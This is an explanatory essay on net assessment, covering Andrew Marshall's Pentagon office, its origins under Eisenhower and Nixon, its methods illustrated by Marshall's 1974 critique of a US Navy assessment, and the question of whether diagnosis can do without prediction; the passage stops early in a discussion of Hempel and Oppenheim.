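# Net assessment: diagnosis instead of prediction in judging military rivalry and AI futures

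## What is net assessment, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Net assessment is a way of comparing long-term rivals, usually states, by weighing both sides' strengths, weaknesses, habits and trends together. Andrew Marshall, an American defence analyst, developed it in the early 1970s and directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. The office is a small staff that advises the secretary of defence directly. The Pentagon closed and then restored it in 2025. A net assessor tries to establish where each side stands, which way their relative position is moving and why, and leaves others to decide what to do. Marshall first compared the military strength of the Soviet Union and the United States. Similar questions now arise about artificial intelligence, where two powers compete and nobody can foresee the outcome.

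Few people have tried to define net assessment closely. Eliot Cohen, who worked for Marshall as a military assistant in the 1980s, called it "the appraisal of military balances", where a balance is the relative standing of rivals in one region or one kind of activity, such as Central Europe or war at sea. Stephen Rosen, a civilian assistant in the Office, preferred "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war". A good account of how things stand on a given day would satisfy Cohen's definition, but Rosen's requires an account of how two large bureaucracies respond to each other over years, including years without fighting.

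Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, quotes both and builds on them to define net assessment as "a multidisciplinary approach to national security analysis that is comparative, diagnostic, and forward-looking". "Comparative" reflects Marshall's argument in 1966 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force, that one can estimate a country's military power only in relation to another's. The comparison requires more than counting forces. Marshall's example was the German attack of 1940, in which the two sides had roughly equal forces and equipment, but the result was a French and British collapse rather than a stalemate. "Diagnostic" means that the assessor identifies a problem or an opportunity but does not recommend a policy. "Forward-looking" refers to long-term trends and to possible futures up to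 twenty-five years away.

Skypek also assumes that relations between states are competitive by nature, which not everyone would accept. This assumption suited the Cold War, but it could mislead where two countries gain most by cooperating, because an assessor who asks only about advantage will describe the relationship as a contest regardless of the facts.

### The Soviet bomber engines

Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, compares the "net" in the name to the one in "net profit". A business subtracts its costs from its gross revenue, and an assessor sets one side's actions against the other's. Defence analysts call the rival's side Red and their own side Blue, so a net assessment covers both Red and Blue. Bracken, a Yale professor with long experience of the method, uses a story from the 1950s to explain why governments did not do this as a matter of course.

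Analysts at RAND were then estimating how hard the Soviet Union could strike the United States with nuclear weapons. The threat came from two types of long-range bomber, which NATO called Bison and Bear. Their engines were so unreliable that few could have reached America without breaking down over the Arctic. Very few intelligence officers knew this, and secrecy rules kept them from talking about it, so RAND's analysts never found out. Their studies overrated Soviet striking power, and the Pentagon officials who read them had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. By Bracken's account, American ideas about how much risk the country could run therefore rested on a false premise.

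For example, suppose one office correctly counts 200 bombers, and another correctly expects American defences to shoot down half of those that arrive. An analyst who combines these findings reports that 100 will get through. But if only a quarter of the bombers can make the crossing, 50 will arrive and 25 will get through, so the analyst's figure is four times too large.

Bracken cites no document for the episode, so it is more useful as an illustration than as history. It illustrates the lack of an integrative judgment, which is one overall judgment on a question that no single field of expertise covers. For example, an estimate of how badly Soviet bombers could hurt the United States depends on knowledge of engines, radar and Soviet war plans, and a specialist in only one of these cannot produce it. Somebody has to combine the parts, and must first know which parts to ask for. RAND's analysts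 could not request a report they did not suspect existed, and the officers who held it may not have realised how much RAND's total depended on it.

Bracken traces the failure to the way large organisations work. They divide a big problem into pieces, give each piece to a department and assume that the pieces will fit back together. In Washington, one of the main divisions was between the armed services, which had the war plans, and the civilian intelligence agencies, which had the knowledge of the Soviet Union. Each side guarded what it had, and the White House did not bring the two together. The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, spent its time on day-to-day coordination and, in Bracken's view, was in no position to combine secret intelligence with long-term strategy.

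The bomber estimate was an easy case in one respect, because a single fact, once shared, would have corrected it by simple multiplication. Most questions about a military balance involve factors with no common unit, such as the training of Soviet tank crews and the cohesion of NATO. An assessor has to weigh these factors by judgment, and no specialist in just one of them can certify the result.

A threat assessment, a standard product of intelligence agencies, covers only the rival. A good one would have included the engine faults, but it would have answered only part of the question, because the damage also depended on American radar, fighters and bases. Marshall likewise wrote in a May 1973 report, quoted by Skypek, that a net assessment covers American forces, programmes and policies as well as foreign ones. Including the home side is hard because the assessor has to judge it as coldly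 as the rival, and because, as Cohen observed, the armed services do not readily give a civilian office studies that criticise their own readiness.

Systems analysis, which Robert McNamara made standard in the Pentagon in the 1960s, is a way to calculate which mix of forces meets a defined objective most efficiently. Net assessment is for questions that are not yet so clearly defined, and it covers factors that systems analysis tends to leave out. Bracken points out, for example, that through their political connections, Soviet weapons-design bureaus got more money than any efficient plan would have given them.

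### From Eisenhower's subcommittee to the Pentagon

The US government had tried to combine the parts before. A National Security Council directive of 19 January 1953 set up a small group to evaluate what Soviet nuclear forces could do to the United States. President Eisenhower took office the next day, although Skypek credits him with founding the group. Eisenhower used the group and made it permanent in 1955, when, after two changes of name, it became the Net Evaluation Subcommittee.

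Lay (1958), the council's executive secretary, circulated Eisenhower's revised instructions in *A Net Evaluation Subcommittee*. Each year the members were to estimate the direct injury that the Soviet Union could inflict on the continental United States in a general war about three years ahead. The evaluation was "net" because they had to allow for American defence programmes and for the harm that American attacks would do to the Soviet ability to strike. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, presided, and the heads of the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and civil defence had seats.

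Two of the provisions fit poorly with that purpose. Eisenhower wanted one combined picture, but he did not expect members to take responsibility for conclusions outside their own agency's field, so none of them had to answer for the whole. The chairman was also to write security rules to prevent the assembly of "an unwarranted amount of sensitive information in one document". The fear of spies behind those rules was reasonable, but the same fear had kept the engine reports from RAND.

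Even so, Eisenhower read the evaluations. After the January 1956 report, he described in his diary a country in almost total economic collapse, where about 65 per cent of the population needed medical care and most of them could not get it.

In December 1964 McNamara, the secretary of defence, argued for abolishing the subcommittee because its studies duplicated work by the Joint Chiefs and his own office, and its latest report was not an adequate basis for planning. The LBJ Library's *NSAM # 327* (1965) file dates the subcommittee's end to 18 March 1965. Skypek thinks the timing was poor because the 1963 test ban treaty had just made Soviet nuclear work harder to monitor. The Pentagon later gained an office for net *technical* assessment, whose staff compared individual American and Soviet weapons systems but did not assess the wider competition.

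President Nixon revived the wider question. He was unhappy with the CIA's reporting on Soviet forces, and a review by James Schlesinger in March 1971 had found serious faults in the intelligence agencies' work. On 5 November, Nixon (1971) ordered a reorganisation in *Organization and Management of the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Community*, giving among his reasons that American military superiority was no longer beyond question. Well down the list of changes, "as a related matter", he created a Net Assessment Group within the National Security Council staff to review all intelligence products and compare American capabilities with those of threatening governments. Marshall left RAND in 1972 and took charge of the group.

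Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, did not order a start until 29 March 1973 (Kissinger, 1973, *Program for National Net Assessment*). Marshall's memoranda in the same file show why it was delayed. The group had proposed a first study in August 1972, comparing the efficiency of the American and Soviet military establishments. Melvin Laird, then secretary of defence, opposed it. He did not want an interdepartmental group to do the work, and he complained that nobody had a well-understood method for it. In October Kissinger agreed to begin with a paper on definitions, but only after the election. By 7 March 1973 Marshall was offering Kissinger five options, the last of which was to give up.

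Another of the five options was to convene the departments to define net assessment. Marshall doubted that such a group would produce much of value, and described the option as a "ploy" to get the main players involved before the real studies began. He recommended a direct talk with the new secretary of defence, Elliot Richardson. Kissinger's order of 29 March instead convened the departments. The official definition of net assessment came out of this exercise, which Marshall chaired.

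Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was the only principal to object to the group's report. He thought the concept was still ill-defined and that civilians should not be assessing military matters. Kissinger nevertheless announced Nixon's approval in June, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. Schlesinger, a friend of Marshall's from RAND, was by then on his way to becoming secretary of defence. On 1 September, Kissinger (1973) commissioned the first national net assessment in *National Security Study Memorandum 186*. The Pentagon was to compare what each superpower paid to produce, maintain and operate similar forces, starting with ground forces.

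Marshall soon followed the work to the Department of Defense. *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, a chapter of the department's official history, counts Schlesinger's taking of Marshall and the whole net assessment process from Kissinger's staff among Schlesinger's lasting legacies. The move put Marshall close to the evidence on the American side and under a secretary who wanted the work, but it also put him inside one of the departments whose separation from one another had caused the original problem.

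Accounts of the founding give different dates. Skypek traces the Office to a Pentagon directive of 6 December 1971 on a "Director of Net Assessment", while the Department of Defense's list of senior officials dates the post to 1973. Both could be right, because Marshall told Kissinger in a memorandum of March 1973 that the net assessment effort serving Laird had never really produced anything. This suggests that the post was created on paper in 1971 but there was no working office until 1973. Skypek dates Marshall's appointment to 18 October 1973, and the Department dates it to 16 November. The earlier date may be when the decision was made and the later one when he took up the job, but this is a guess, and the Department's date is safer. The Nixon Library dates a further presidential order, on the "National Net Assessment Process", to 27 November. According to Skypek, this order gave the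 secretary of defence the power to commission assessments.

### Diagnosis, forecast and prescription

An adviser can offer a diagnosis, a forecast or a prescription. Suppose a man tells his doctor that he is always tired. The doctor examines him, looks at his blood tests and tells him that he is moderately anaemic, that the anaemia is worse than last year, and that a slowly bleeding ulcer is causing it. This is a diagnosis, a judgment of what the condition is, how serious it is, which way it is moving and what causes it. Marshall wanted an assessor to cover much the same ground. If the doctor adds that the man will probably be too weak to work by the summer, that is a forecast. If the doctor says this will happen unless he is treated, the forecast is conditional and applies only if he goes untreated. Telling him to take tablets and stop taking aspirin is a prescription.

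People can agree on one of the three and disagree on another. Two doctors who agree about the ulcer may disagree about the tablets, because the choice of treatment also depends on side effects, cost and what the patient will tolerate. Likewise, a secretary of defence who accepts that the Soviet army is gaining on NATO's may respond with more tanks, with arms talks or with nothing. That choice depends on money and politics, which an assessor has no special standing to judge. Bracken calls choosing a strategy the policymaker's job and writes that net assessors "rarely" recommend one.

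In a memorandum of 10 April 1973, which Skypek reproduces in part, Marshall asked assessors for "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions". This was a change from the 1950s, when Eisenhower had left his subcommittee free to submit recommendations. When Kissinger commissioned the first assessment, he likewise asked for the state of the competition, its trends, each side's advantages and the problems and opportunities these implied, but not for recommendations.

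In his 1973 sentence, Marshall contrasted diagnosis with *action*, not prediction, and those around him plainly expected some view of the future. Eisenhower's evaluators wrote about a date three years ahead, and the Department of Defense requires its director of net assessment to compare "future prospects" as well as standing and trends. Marshall's sentence does not support the further claim that an assessor can diagnose a rivalry without predicting its course.

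## How is a net assessment made?

No manual sets out how to make a net assessment. Lopez Arellano (2017), a Mexican naval officer, looked for a step-by-step account while writing a thesis also called *Net Assessment* and found none. Skypek reports that people learn the work more by apprenticeship than by study. He describes four "pillars" of an assessment: long-term trends, doctrine (a military's settled ideas about how to fight), asymmetries and scenarios. An asymmetry is a lasting difference between rivals that gives one of them an advantage or a weakness. A scenario is a possible course of events that an assessor uses to test a judgment, not as a forecast. Skypek leaves the order of the pillars to the assessor, but the assessor must first decide whom to compare, over what period and by what measure, because tracing a trend depends on those choices.

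### Choosing the rivals and the period

Choosing the right rival is difficult. In the 1970s, as Bracken tells it, General Motors (GM) watched Ford and Chrysler, which used the same technology and hired from the same labour markets. It overlooked Toyota and Nissan, which managed inventory and production in a fundamentally different way. The Japanese firms then took market share from GM and Ford for thirty years. Even a perfect comparison with Ford would not have shown GM's managers this threat.

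Bracken also advises assessors to look for important questions that nobody has studied. A rough answer to a neglected question can be worth more than another refinement of the answer to a familiar one. In the 1970s, Bracken attended a Pentagon briefing where Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, boasted that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. An official asked how anyone could be an expert on that. Kahn answered that he had put two junior people on it for a couple of days the week before, which was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it.

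Officials tend to think about the week's news or the four or eight years of a presidency, so they can miss slower changes. Bracken gives the example of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan, which increased from almost none in the mid-1980s to more than 800 when he wrote in 2006, an average of about 40 a year. An official who asked every January whether China was about to attack could have correctly answered "no" twenty times without noticing how much more exposed the island had become. Many of the missiles could also reach far beyond Taiwan, so the build-up affected the rest of East Asia too.

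Assessors can describe the past twenty years much more reliably than the next twenty. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) explained that a major power can redirect only a small part of its military budget in any one year, because the rest pays for troops, overheads and programmes already under way. Someone who knows the current programmes can therefore say a good deal about the next few years. Marshall thought that useful forecasts beyond about four or five years would require an understanding of how military organisations make decisions, which nobody had. So a long assessment relies on records for the past, known programmes for the near future and imagined scenarios after that, and readers need to know which of these supports each statement.

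### Choosing what to measure

A measure is a quantity, such as ship tonnage, that an assessor uses to compare rivals. Marshall's 1966 paper is mostly about why the obvious measures fail. Because he held that power is relative, he thought the then-common statement that American forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960 meant little unless one also knew how much other countries' forces had grown. The Institute for Strategic Studies in London published a yearly list of each country's divisions, ships, manpower and spending. Marshall found the list very useful as a description, but he called such a tabulation an "evasion" as an estimate of power, because it leaves out what one country's forces could do against another's.

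In Marshall's example of France in 1940, Skypek adds, the Allies had more forces overall but fewer in the sector where the main German breakthrough came, and the Germans had developed new ways of using theirs. A comparison of national totals would not have shown either fact. According to a Washington Free Beacon review of *The Last Warrior*, a biography of Marshall by two of his former staff, Marshall later pointed out that the methods Americans used in the 1970s to compare their forces with Soviet ones would not have predicted the German victory either. Numbers are still useful, since, as Skypek notes, states with larger forces have won most of their wars against states with smaller ones.

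Marshall wanted a serious estimate to include descriptions of both sides' forces and a way to calculate who would win in a specified situation. The situation includes the location, how the war began and each side's technology. Location alone can reverse the conclusion drawn from comparing total forces. For example, analysts had drawn lines on a map of Asia to show how far forward the United States and China could each supply a given number of units over the existing transport routes. Contrary to common opinion, the line where the two were equal ran rather far into the continent, even in difficult areas such as India's northern border.

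Marshall even doubted that one can rank countries by power. Suppose country A's submarines could starve island country B into surrender, and B's bombers could defeat landlocked country C. It does not follow that A could defeat C, because A's submarines would be useless there. A single score for "military power" would rank all three countries despite this.

In *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, Watts (2017) examined a range of historical cases and concluded that there is no general method for choosing criteria, and that the choice always has a subjective element. Watts, one of Marshall's biographers, who served twice in the Office, begins with the German submarine campaign in the Atlantic. People usually track the campaign by the tonnage of merchant ships sunk each month. In November 1942, German submarines sank nearly 730,000 tons of Allied shipping, and Germany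 lost only 13 submarines. By this measure Germany was winning, and many at the time and later believed that it had come close to cutting Britain off from America.

Watts rejects that belief. A count of sinkings leaves out the ships that the Allies were building and the cargoes that arrived. The total for all losses is also misleading because it includes accidents, which sank about a quarter of the merchant ships lost in the war. The monthly totals don't explain why the Allies won, either. Most historians credit better anti-submarine methods and code-breaking, which tonnage figures don't show. Watts admits that he did not pick his cases at random, but a few cases that need very different measures are enough to show that no single measure suits them all.

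### Tracing trends

After choosing some measures, the assessor follows them together over the whole period. Skypek imagines a country, Green, that buys combat aircraft for ten years but cannot afford precision weapons for them. Then its economy grows quickly and it buys them. Its neighbour, Orange, has no similar weapons. The military balance may shift in a year when the number of Green's aircraft hardly changes. An assessor who had been following the aircraft, the economy and the missing weapons together could have warned Orange that only a shortage of money was holding Green back.

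Beliefs about a military balance can lag well behind the balance itself. Bracken cites the journalist John Gunther, who wrote in October 1941 that Britain was, as everyone knew, the strongest military power in Asia. Gunther had interviewed leaders in six countries that summer, and the statement had been true for nearly a century. Within a few months, the war with Japan had shown that Britain was a distant third behind the United States and Japan. Governments act on what they believe, so assessors study perceptions separately from forces. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) reports that when Marshall became director, Schlesinger asked him to start a research programme on which features of American forces Soviet leaders noticed and which impressed them.

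### How organisations shape forces

Two countries with the same weapons may use them differently, so an assessor also studies how each side would fight. Published doctrine is one source, but Marshall had learned to be careful with it because Soviet military writing and spending often changed independently of each other. In Stalin's last years, Soviet military journals contained almost no new thinking, yet the country began its atomic weapons and missile programmes and a major air defence effort. After his death there was a lively debate on doctrine, but the forces changed little. Marshall also warned against reading a Soviet article as its author's private opinion. When a tank marshal argued against relying on missiles, he was probably defending the tank forces' budget.

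Marshall thought that most analysts made a deeper mistake by treating a government as one rational person. In a 1954 RAND forecast, for example, three social scientists tried to work out where the Soviet Union would base its long-range bombers. They considered the weather, the terrain, and the distances to targets, enemy airpower and supplies. They concluded that the best area was in Western Siberia along the Trans-Siberian Railway, deep inside the country and hard for American bombers to reach. But the Soviets kept their bases near the coast, as the Washington Free Beacon review relates. They had put them there when their aircraft could not fly far, and did not move them inland as the range increased.

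The forecasters had asked where a sensible planner with a blank map would put the bases. Marshall and Joseph Loftus, a RAND colleague who had worked in Air Force intelligence, asked them why March Air Force Base, in southern California, was where it was. The American military had chosen its base locations in the 1920s, when aircraft had a short range and the main task was to defend the borders. If the US Air Force still used bases it would not have chosen in 1954, the Soviet air force might well do the same. Anyone who relied on the forecast would have thought Soviet bombers were safer from attack than they were.

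Marshall and Loftus then studied how Soviet forces had developed since 1945, and Balzer summarises their findings. The Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had a separate air defence service, which held a leading place in its military. The Ground Forces, which at first controlled the long-range missiles, cared most about war on the European continent. Both facts fitted a country that Germany had invaded in 1941, and they help explain why the Soviets spent more on air defence than on strategic offensive forces until the early 1960s. American analysts had expected them to rush to build intercontinental bombers and missiles.

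Those analysts were mirror-imaging: assuming that a rival thinks as they do. In Balzer's account, Robert McNamara did the same in 1965 when he said the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to compete. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. By 1975 the Soviet Union had 1,572 on land and 815 on submarines.

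Balzer admires Schlesinger and Marshall and favours their explanation by organisational habit, but some of his evidence points to other causes. He reports that the first Soviet intercontinental missile was a poor design, so technical failure as well as habit kept the early force small. The build-up of the late 1960s is also hard to explain by habit alone, because a military that had long favoured shorter-range weapons overtook the United States in intercontinental ones within about ten years. Knowing an organisation's habits tells an assessor what it will probably keep doing if nothing disturbs it, but is a weaker guide to when those habits will change. Marshall acknowledged in 1966 that good models of how military bureaucracies decide did not yet exist.

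### Finding asymmetries

Military planners tend to want whatever the rival has, which Marshall called the "symmetry syndrome". If an opponent buys bombers, planners ask for more bombers, even though air defences might be a better answer. Matching the rival saves them the difficult work of calculating what would happen in a war. An assessor looks for the differences between the two sides that these planners want to remove.

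Marshall's best example comes from a 1958 conference between East and West on preventing surprise attacks. The Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers. The Soviet delegates thought that no attack could begin without a movement of ground forces, so they wanted inspectors in a narrow zone of Central Europe. Each side tried to change the other's mind. Marshall pointed out that the West could have used this difference to offer a trade, in which the Soviets would watch Western ground forces and the West would watch Soviet missiles. Nobody proposed it, because everyone assumed that a fair agreement had to treat both sides identically.

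An asymmetry can also be an opportunity to impose costs. Balzer describes how Marshall and Schlesinger, before Marshall ran the Office, argued that the Soviet fondness for air defence helped the United States because it took money away from more threatening weapons. New American bombers would keep the Soviets spending on air defence. Pointing out this habit and its cost is diagnosis, but recommending the bombers is prescription. Marshall did prescribe, recommending in a RAND paper that the United States steer the arms competition into areas where it had the advantage. An assessor can easily slide from diagnosis to prescription, because someone who describes an opportunity has usually already thought of a way to use it.

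### Testing the picture with scenarios and war games

By this stage the assessor has a picture of the balance, but it may be wrong or hold only in some circumstances. To test it, the assessor builds scenarios by extending the trends in several plausible directions, and asks how the two sides would fare in each. In a war game, people act out the scenario. In the basic form Skypek describes, a Red team and a Blue team play the two sides, and a neutral Control team decides the results of their moves. The assessor is mainly interested in the decisions. If Red does something that Blue had thought pointless, Blue may have misread what its rival wants.

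A game's quality depends on its players and its scoring. In RAND's planning game SAFE, Red and Blue teams designed forces over a number of years. Marshall reported that these forces were far too tidy, even when the rules restricted how players could divide their budgets. The players scrapped ineffective weapons quickly, pursued one clear set of aims and spent a larger share on new equipment than any real military did. They behaved like the rational planners that Marshall had criticised analysts for imagining. An American who plays Red may still be mirror-imaging, making the choices an American would make in Red's position.

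Scoring can also distort a game. According to the Washington Free Beacon review, the scoring in some of RAND's early games of nuclear war made it more important to keep a few ruined miles of West Germany than to save millions of lives in North America. Players who put the territory first were responding sensibly to flawed scoring.

Assessors rarely use large computer models. Bracken objects that model-builders tend to choose their assumptions for convenience and say little about how uncertain the relationships in their models are. He prefers to use simple models and numbers and think at length about what they mean. This makes the work easier for an outsider to follow but more dependent on the assessor's judgment, since a simple model will not settle much by itself.

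### Correcting the Navy's assessment

By early 1974 the US Navy had produced a net assessment comparing itself with the Soviet Navy. It mattered because Schlesinger, by then secretary of defence, thought about American forces in terms of three main balances: long-range nuclear weapons, Central Europe and the sea. On 7 February, Marshall sent Rear Admiral Harry Train nine pages of criticism, *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (1974). The memorandum, since declassified, shows an assessor checking a balance piece by piece.

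Judging by Marshall's comments, the Navy argued roughly that the American fleet was declining relative to the Soviet one, that the Soviets could build ships faster, and that the Navy's planned programmes, above all a new anti-ship missile called HARPOON, would solve the problem. Marshall thought the message "essentially correct", but he found the measures so crude that anyone with moderate expertise could attack them.

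Marshall began with the charts of ratios, which showed only how the two fleets were changing relative to each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American fleet shrinks from 900 ships to 600 while the Soviet fleet grows from 200 to 300. The American advantage falls from 4.5:1 to 2:1, which looks alarming on a chart even though the American fleet is still twice as large. Marshall accepted that the US Navy had declined in relative size, and perhaps in power. He saw little support for the conclusion that the Soviets had reached parity, because nobody knew how to put the two curves on one absolute scale.

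The charts of offensive strength had a different fault. One counted platforms (the ships and aircraft that carry weapons), so an American aircraft carrier counted the same as one Soviet missile ship or even one Soviet bomber. Since a carrier holds dozens of aircraft, this made the United States look weaker than it was. Another counted weapons, and treated a carrier aircraft with a guided bomb as equal to a second-generation Soviet anti-ship missile. Marshall's wording suggests that he thought this overstated American strength.

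Marshall asked why neither chart included submarines armed with torpedoes. He did not say which side the omission favoured, but he noted elsewhere in the memorandum that in studies of a war at sea, the United States usually won the fleet engagements and lost ships to Soviet submarines. Including the submarines would therefore probably have made the comparison more favourable to the Soviets.

He was sure that a simple count of anti-submarine forces greatly understated the American advantage, because American equipment was better. He suggested weighting each platform by its chance of destroying a submarine in a standard situation. Suppose Blue has 100 ships, each with a 30 per cent chance, and Red has 150 ships, each with a 10 per cent chance. Red has more ships, but after weighting, Blue leads by two to one, with 30 expected successes against 15.

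HARPOON had a similar effect on the Navy's chart of offensive platforms, where its deployment alone reversed the balance. Marshall asked why the Navy had not done this before if it was so easy, whether the Soviets would let it happen, and whether the missile was really that good. Presumably the chart counted a ship as offensive once it carried an anti-ship missile, so a single purchase could add a large part of the fleet at once. Marshall agreed that having some such missile was enormously better than having none. But a measure that one small, first-generation missile can reverse is a poor guide to the balance before or after it arrives. He thought the Navy's optimism about HARPOON was as unjustified as the gloom he often heard about the fleet.

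Marshall instead proposed a set of curves showing how many tons of weapons each side could deliver at each distance from its ships. The curve for missiles would drop sharply at their maximum range. The curve for carrier aircraft would slope more gently, because an aircraft can fly farther by carrying fewer bombs. A reader could then see that one navy was stronger at short range and the other at long range, which a single total would not show. Marshall knew the curves would not show whether the weapons reached their targets, and he offered them only as something worth trying.

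He next asked which forces would take part. Most major naval studies counted Soviet land-based bombers as a threat to American ships but ignored the American and allied land-based fighters that could shoot them down. Air Force fighters in Iceland and Norway, for instance, might intercept the bombers before they came within range of the ships. Including these fighters makes the American position look better. But Marshall had warned in 1966 that one cannot simply add allies' forces together, because their training differs and they may want different things in a crisis.

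From 1968 to 1972, a hard period for the US Navy, American yards produced 1,513,000 tons of warships and support ships, almost three times the 511,000 tons that Soviet yards produced. This was strong evidence against the Navy's claim that the Soviets could outbuild the United States. But tonnage is a crude measure, since a large supply ship weighs more than several missile boats, and five years of output does not show the most a country could have built. Marshall did not treat the figures as final. He said the Navy's claim surprised him and asked to discuss its basis.

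By this point the United States looks considerably stronger than the Navy had suggested, but the Navy still had reason to worry because the two fleets had different jobs. The United States had to keep sea routes open, carry forces overseas and protect them there. The Soviet Union had the easier role of "spoilers", as Marshall put it, and had designed its fleet for that. A navy that must get convoys across an ocean has to defend them all the way, while its opponent can choose where to attack. Marshall was therefore not sure that a fleet only equal to the Soviet one would be enough for the United States to meet its objectives.

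The United States also did not need to control every sea. Marshall thought it could not hope to control the Barents Sea, off the Soviet Arctic coast, at the start of a war, and that buying forces to try would probably be a mistake. The right test was whether the Navy could carry out the particular tasks that mattered, and it might be able to do some but not others.

The choice of war scenario also affected the diagnosis, not just the odds of winning. Many naval studies assumed a long "War at Sea" in which neither side bombed the other's ports and the fighting did not spread to land. Marshall asked how such a war could start, how it could stay at sea and what either side would count as winning. In this scenario the main American weakness was submarine attack, so the remedy seemed to be more anti-submarine forces. Officials in 1974 found other wars more plausible, such as a short war in Europe,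 a clash in the eastern Mediterranean or a limited war in the Persian Gulf. In those, Marshall wrote, anti-submarine forces would not help much, and the Navy would need more numerous and flexible offensive forces. If a war in Europe lasted only a few weeks, as Soviet supply plans suggested, convoys might hardly matter, because most reinforcements would have to go by air.

What remains is to write the overall judgment. Skypek's outline for a finished assessment starts with trends, differences in doctrine, perceptions and scenarios. It then sets out the main asymmetries, the opportunities, the effect of other countries and the questions that need more work. Marshall's memorandum stops short of this. He endorsed the Navy's general conclusions and asked for a long effort to improve the comparison. A judgment based on his corrections might read:

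*The US Navy has lost ground to the Soviet Navy, but the evidence does not show that it has lost its lead. It has recently built about three times the tonnage, its anti-submarine forces are better, and it can get help from allies and from aircraft on land. It also has the harder task. In a long war at sea its main danger would be submarines, and in a short or limited war it would be a shortage of flexible offensive forces. HARPOON will help, by an amount that depends on the Soviet response. We do not yet know how much each fleet could deliver at different distances, or how much difference convoys would make to a war in Europe.*

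No formula produces this paragraph from the figures. Another assessor could accept all of Marshall's corrections but give more weight to the submarines, or less to the allies, and reach a more pessimistic conclusion.

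## Can a diagnosis do without prediction?

In the April 1973 memorandum where he asked for diagnosis, Marshall also gave net assessors four questions. According to Skypek, they are whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse or better, and what its underlying causes are. All four are in the present tense, which suggests that an assessor could answer them from evidence about the past and present and leave the future to forecasters.

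Schäfer, Verbovszky and Schaal (2026), in *Net Assessment als strategische Analysefähigkeit*, come close to this view. Their literature review for a German military research institute separates net assessment from "strategic foresight", which explores alternative futures. They say an assessor mainly compares the rivals' strengths and weaknesses, and that forecasting is not central. But they also write that assessors usually study periods of ten to thirty years. They want Germany to adopt the method partly so that it can anticipate strategic surprises, which requires some expectation about what may happen.

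### What the four questions ask about the future

Suppose a rival has 300 warships. That is a problem for the United States only if the ships could stop it from doing something it wants to do, such as supplying Europe in a war. An assessor who says "yes, we have a problem" is therefore claiming that something bad would or might happen in some circumstances.

The size of a problem depends on how bad the result would be and how likely the circumstances are that would lead to it. In the naval case of 1974, losing the Atlantic convoys in a long war at sea would have been a disaster, while a shortage of flexible forces might have done less damage in a short war that was more likely. An assessor who ranks one above the other has judged which war is more likely, even if the report contains no probabilities.

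Whether things are getting worse can be a question purely about the past, but the answer may then be of little use. Konecny (1988), a US Navy lieutenant who wrote a thesis also called *Net Assessment*, gives an example. The Navy used to measure the Soviet naval threat by the number of days that Soviet ships spent outside their home waters, which rose until 1984 and then began to fall. Konecny suggests that the Soviets may have been saving money, building fewer but larger ships, or keeping ships in port until they needed them. They were also bringing in large modern warships and would soon have a new aircraft carrier, so he doubted that the threat had shrunk. The records showed that ship-days had fallen, but to know whether the problem was shrinking, an analyst had to judge what the ships could do if they left port.

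A reader is also likely to take "getting worse" to mean that things will be worse next year unless we act. An assessor who means only that things got worse up to last month should say so, because the two claims need different evidence.

The question about causes is the least tied to the future. If a bleeding ulcer caused a man's anaemia, then he would not have become anaemic without the ulcer. This usually gives a reason to expect improvement if the bleeding stops. But sometimes it is too late to act on a cause by the time anyone identifies it. A woman may limp because she had polio as a child, and no treatment for the virus would help her now. Similarly, an assessor might correctly blame an American naval decline on ten years of low shipbuilding without having shown that more shipbuilding would restore the lead, since the rival could build more too.

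The Office's formal duties covered the future more explicitly than the four questions did. The directive that Konecny reproduces required the director to assess "current and projected" American and foreign capabilities. Konecny also quotes a 1979 description of the Office's job as helping the secretary of defence think about where the country had been, where it was and where it was going.

### Sorting the claims in an assessment

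An assessment can contain at least five kinds of claim. A *present-state claim* describes how things are now, a *trend* describes how they have changed up to now, and a *causal claim* explains why. A *conditional forecast* predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds. An *unconditional dated forecast* predicts what will happen by a given date, whatever else happens. The table applies these categories to a short invented assessment of Arden and Brava, two countries that both claim an island where Arden keeps a garrison.

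| Sentence in the assessment | Kind of claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Arden has 12 submarines ready for sea and Brava has 8. | Present state | Inspect both fleets |
| Ten years ago Arden had 12 and Brava had 2. | Trend | Look at old records |
| Brava has gained because it now builds submarines at home. | Causal | See whether a larger budget or foreign help explains the gain better |
| Arden's position around the island is weak. | Apparently present state | Unclear |
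| If Brava blockaded the island next year, the garrison would run out of supplies within a month. | Conditional forecast | Wait for a blockade, or test parts of the claim in exercises |
| Brava will have more submarines than Arden by the end of 2032. | Unconditional dated forecast | Count them in 2032 |

The sentence about Arden's weak position is phrased as a description of the present, but nobody could confirm it by looking at the island. An assessor asked what the position was too weak *for* would answer with the sentence about the blockade. If Brava permanently lost interest in the island, Arden would have much less to worry about, even though the numbers of submarines would be the same. "Weak" is therefore shorthand for one or more conditional forecasts.

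The forecast for 2032 is easy to score but not very important, because the number of submarines matters only for what they could do. The forecast about the blockade matters most, but quite possibly nobody will ever score it, because Brava may never try one. Military balances generally have this difficulty, because the most important claims are about wars that both sides hope to avoid.

### Explanation without prediction

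In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers argued about whether one can explain an event that one could not have predicted. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim thought not. Their *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and statements of the particular conditions, and whose conclusion is that the event occurred.

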